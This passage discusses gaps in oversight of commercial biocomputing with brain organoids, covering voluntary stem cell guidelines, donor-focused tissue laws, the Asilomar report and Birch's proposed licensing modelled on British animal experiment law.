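The stem cell guidelines have force mainly because other organizations apply them. University committees use them to review projects, funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check that papers comply. A company that uses private money and doesn't submit its work to a journal may avoid all these checks. If the company sells a device to a university, the university's committee may review how its researchers use the device, but a data centre or hobbyist who buys one may have no such committee.

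Companies still have to follow local laws on human tissue, but these mostly protect donors. Koplin and Savulescu found in 2020 that Australian and American rules covered donors' consent and how researchers obtained and handled human tissue, but not the welfare of organoids. A company with fully informed donors could therefore still be free to stimulate the tissue however it liked.

The Asilomar report briefly discusses biocomputing, including whether donors should give separate consent, what moral status a combined system of organoid and machine might have, and how people should think about creating and destroying neural tissue for computation. It describes these questions as largely theoretical because the technology is at an early stage. This is true of moral status, but less so of consent and the creation and destruction of tissue, since customers already buy such devices and the neurons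 in them eventually die. The report recommends involving industry more in the next stage of the work.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a licence for any company that tries to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To obtain it, the company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency, and help pay to develop one if none existed. He wrote this proposal for AI companies, so it would need some adjustment to cover work with living neurons.

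His proposals for organoids are modelled on the British law on animal experiments, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Scientists need a licence to do anything that could make an animal suffer, and a review board has to weigh the harms against the benefits. Unlike voluntary guidelines, a law like this could bind companies as well as universities. But it would have to cover more than research, because a customer who rents a culture to run a program may not be doing an experiment. A law that regulated only experiments would leave most of a commercial device's use unregulated.
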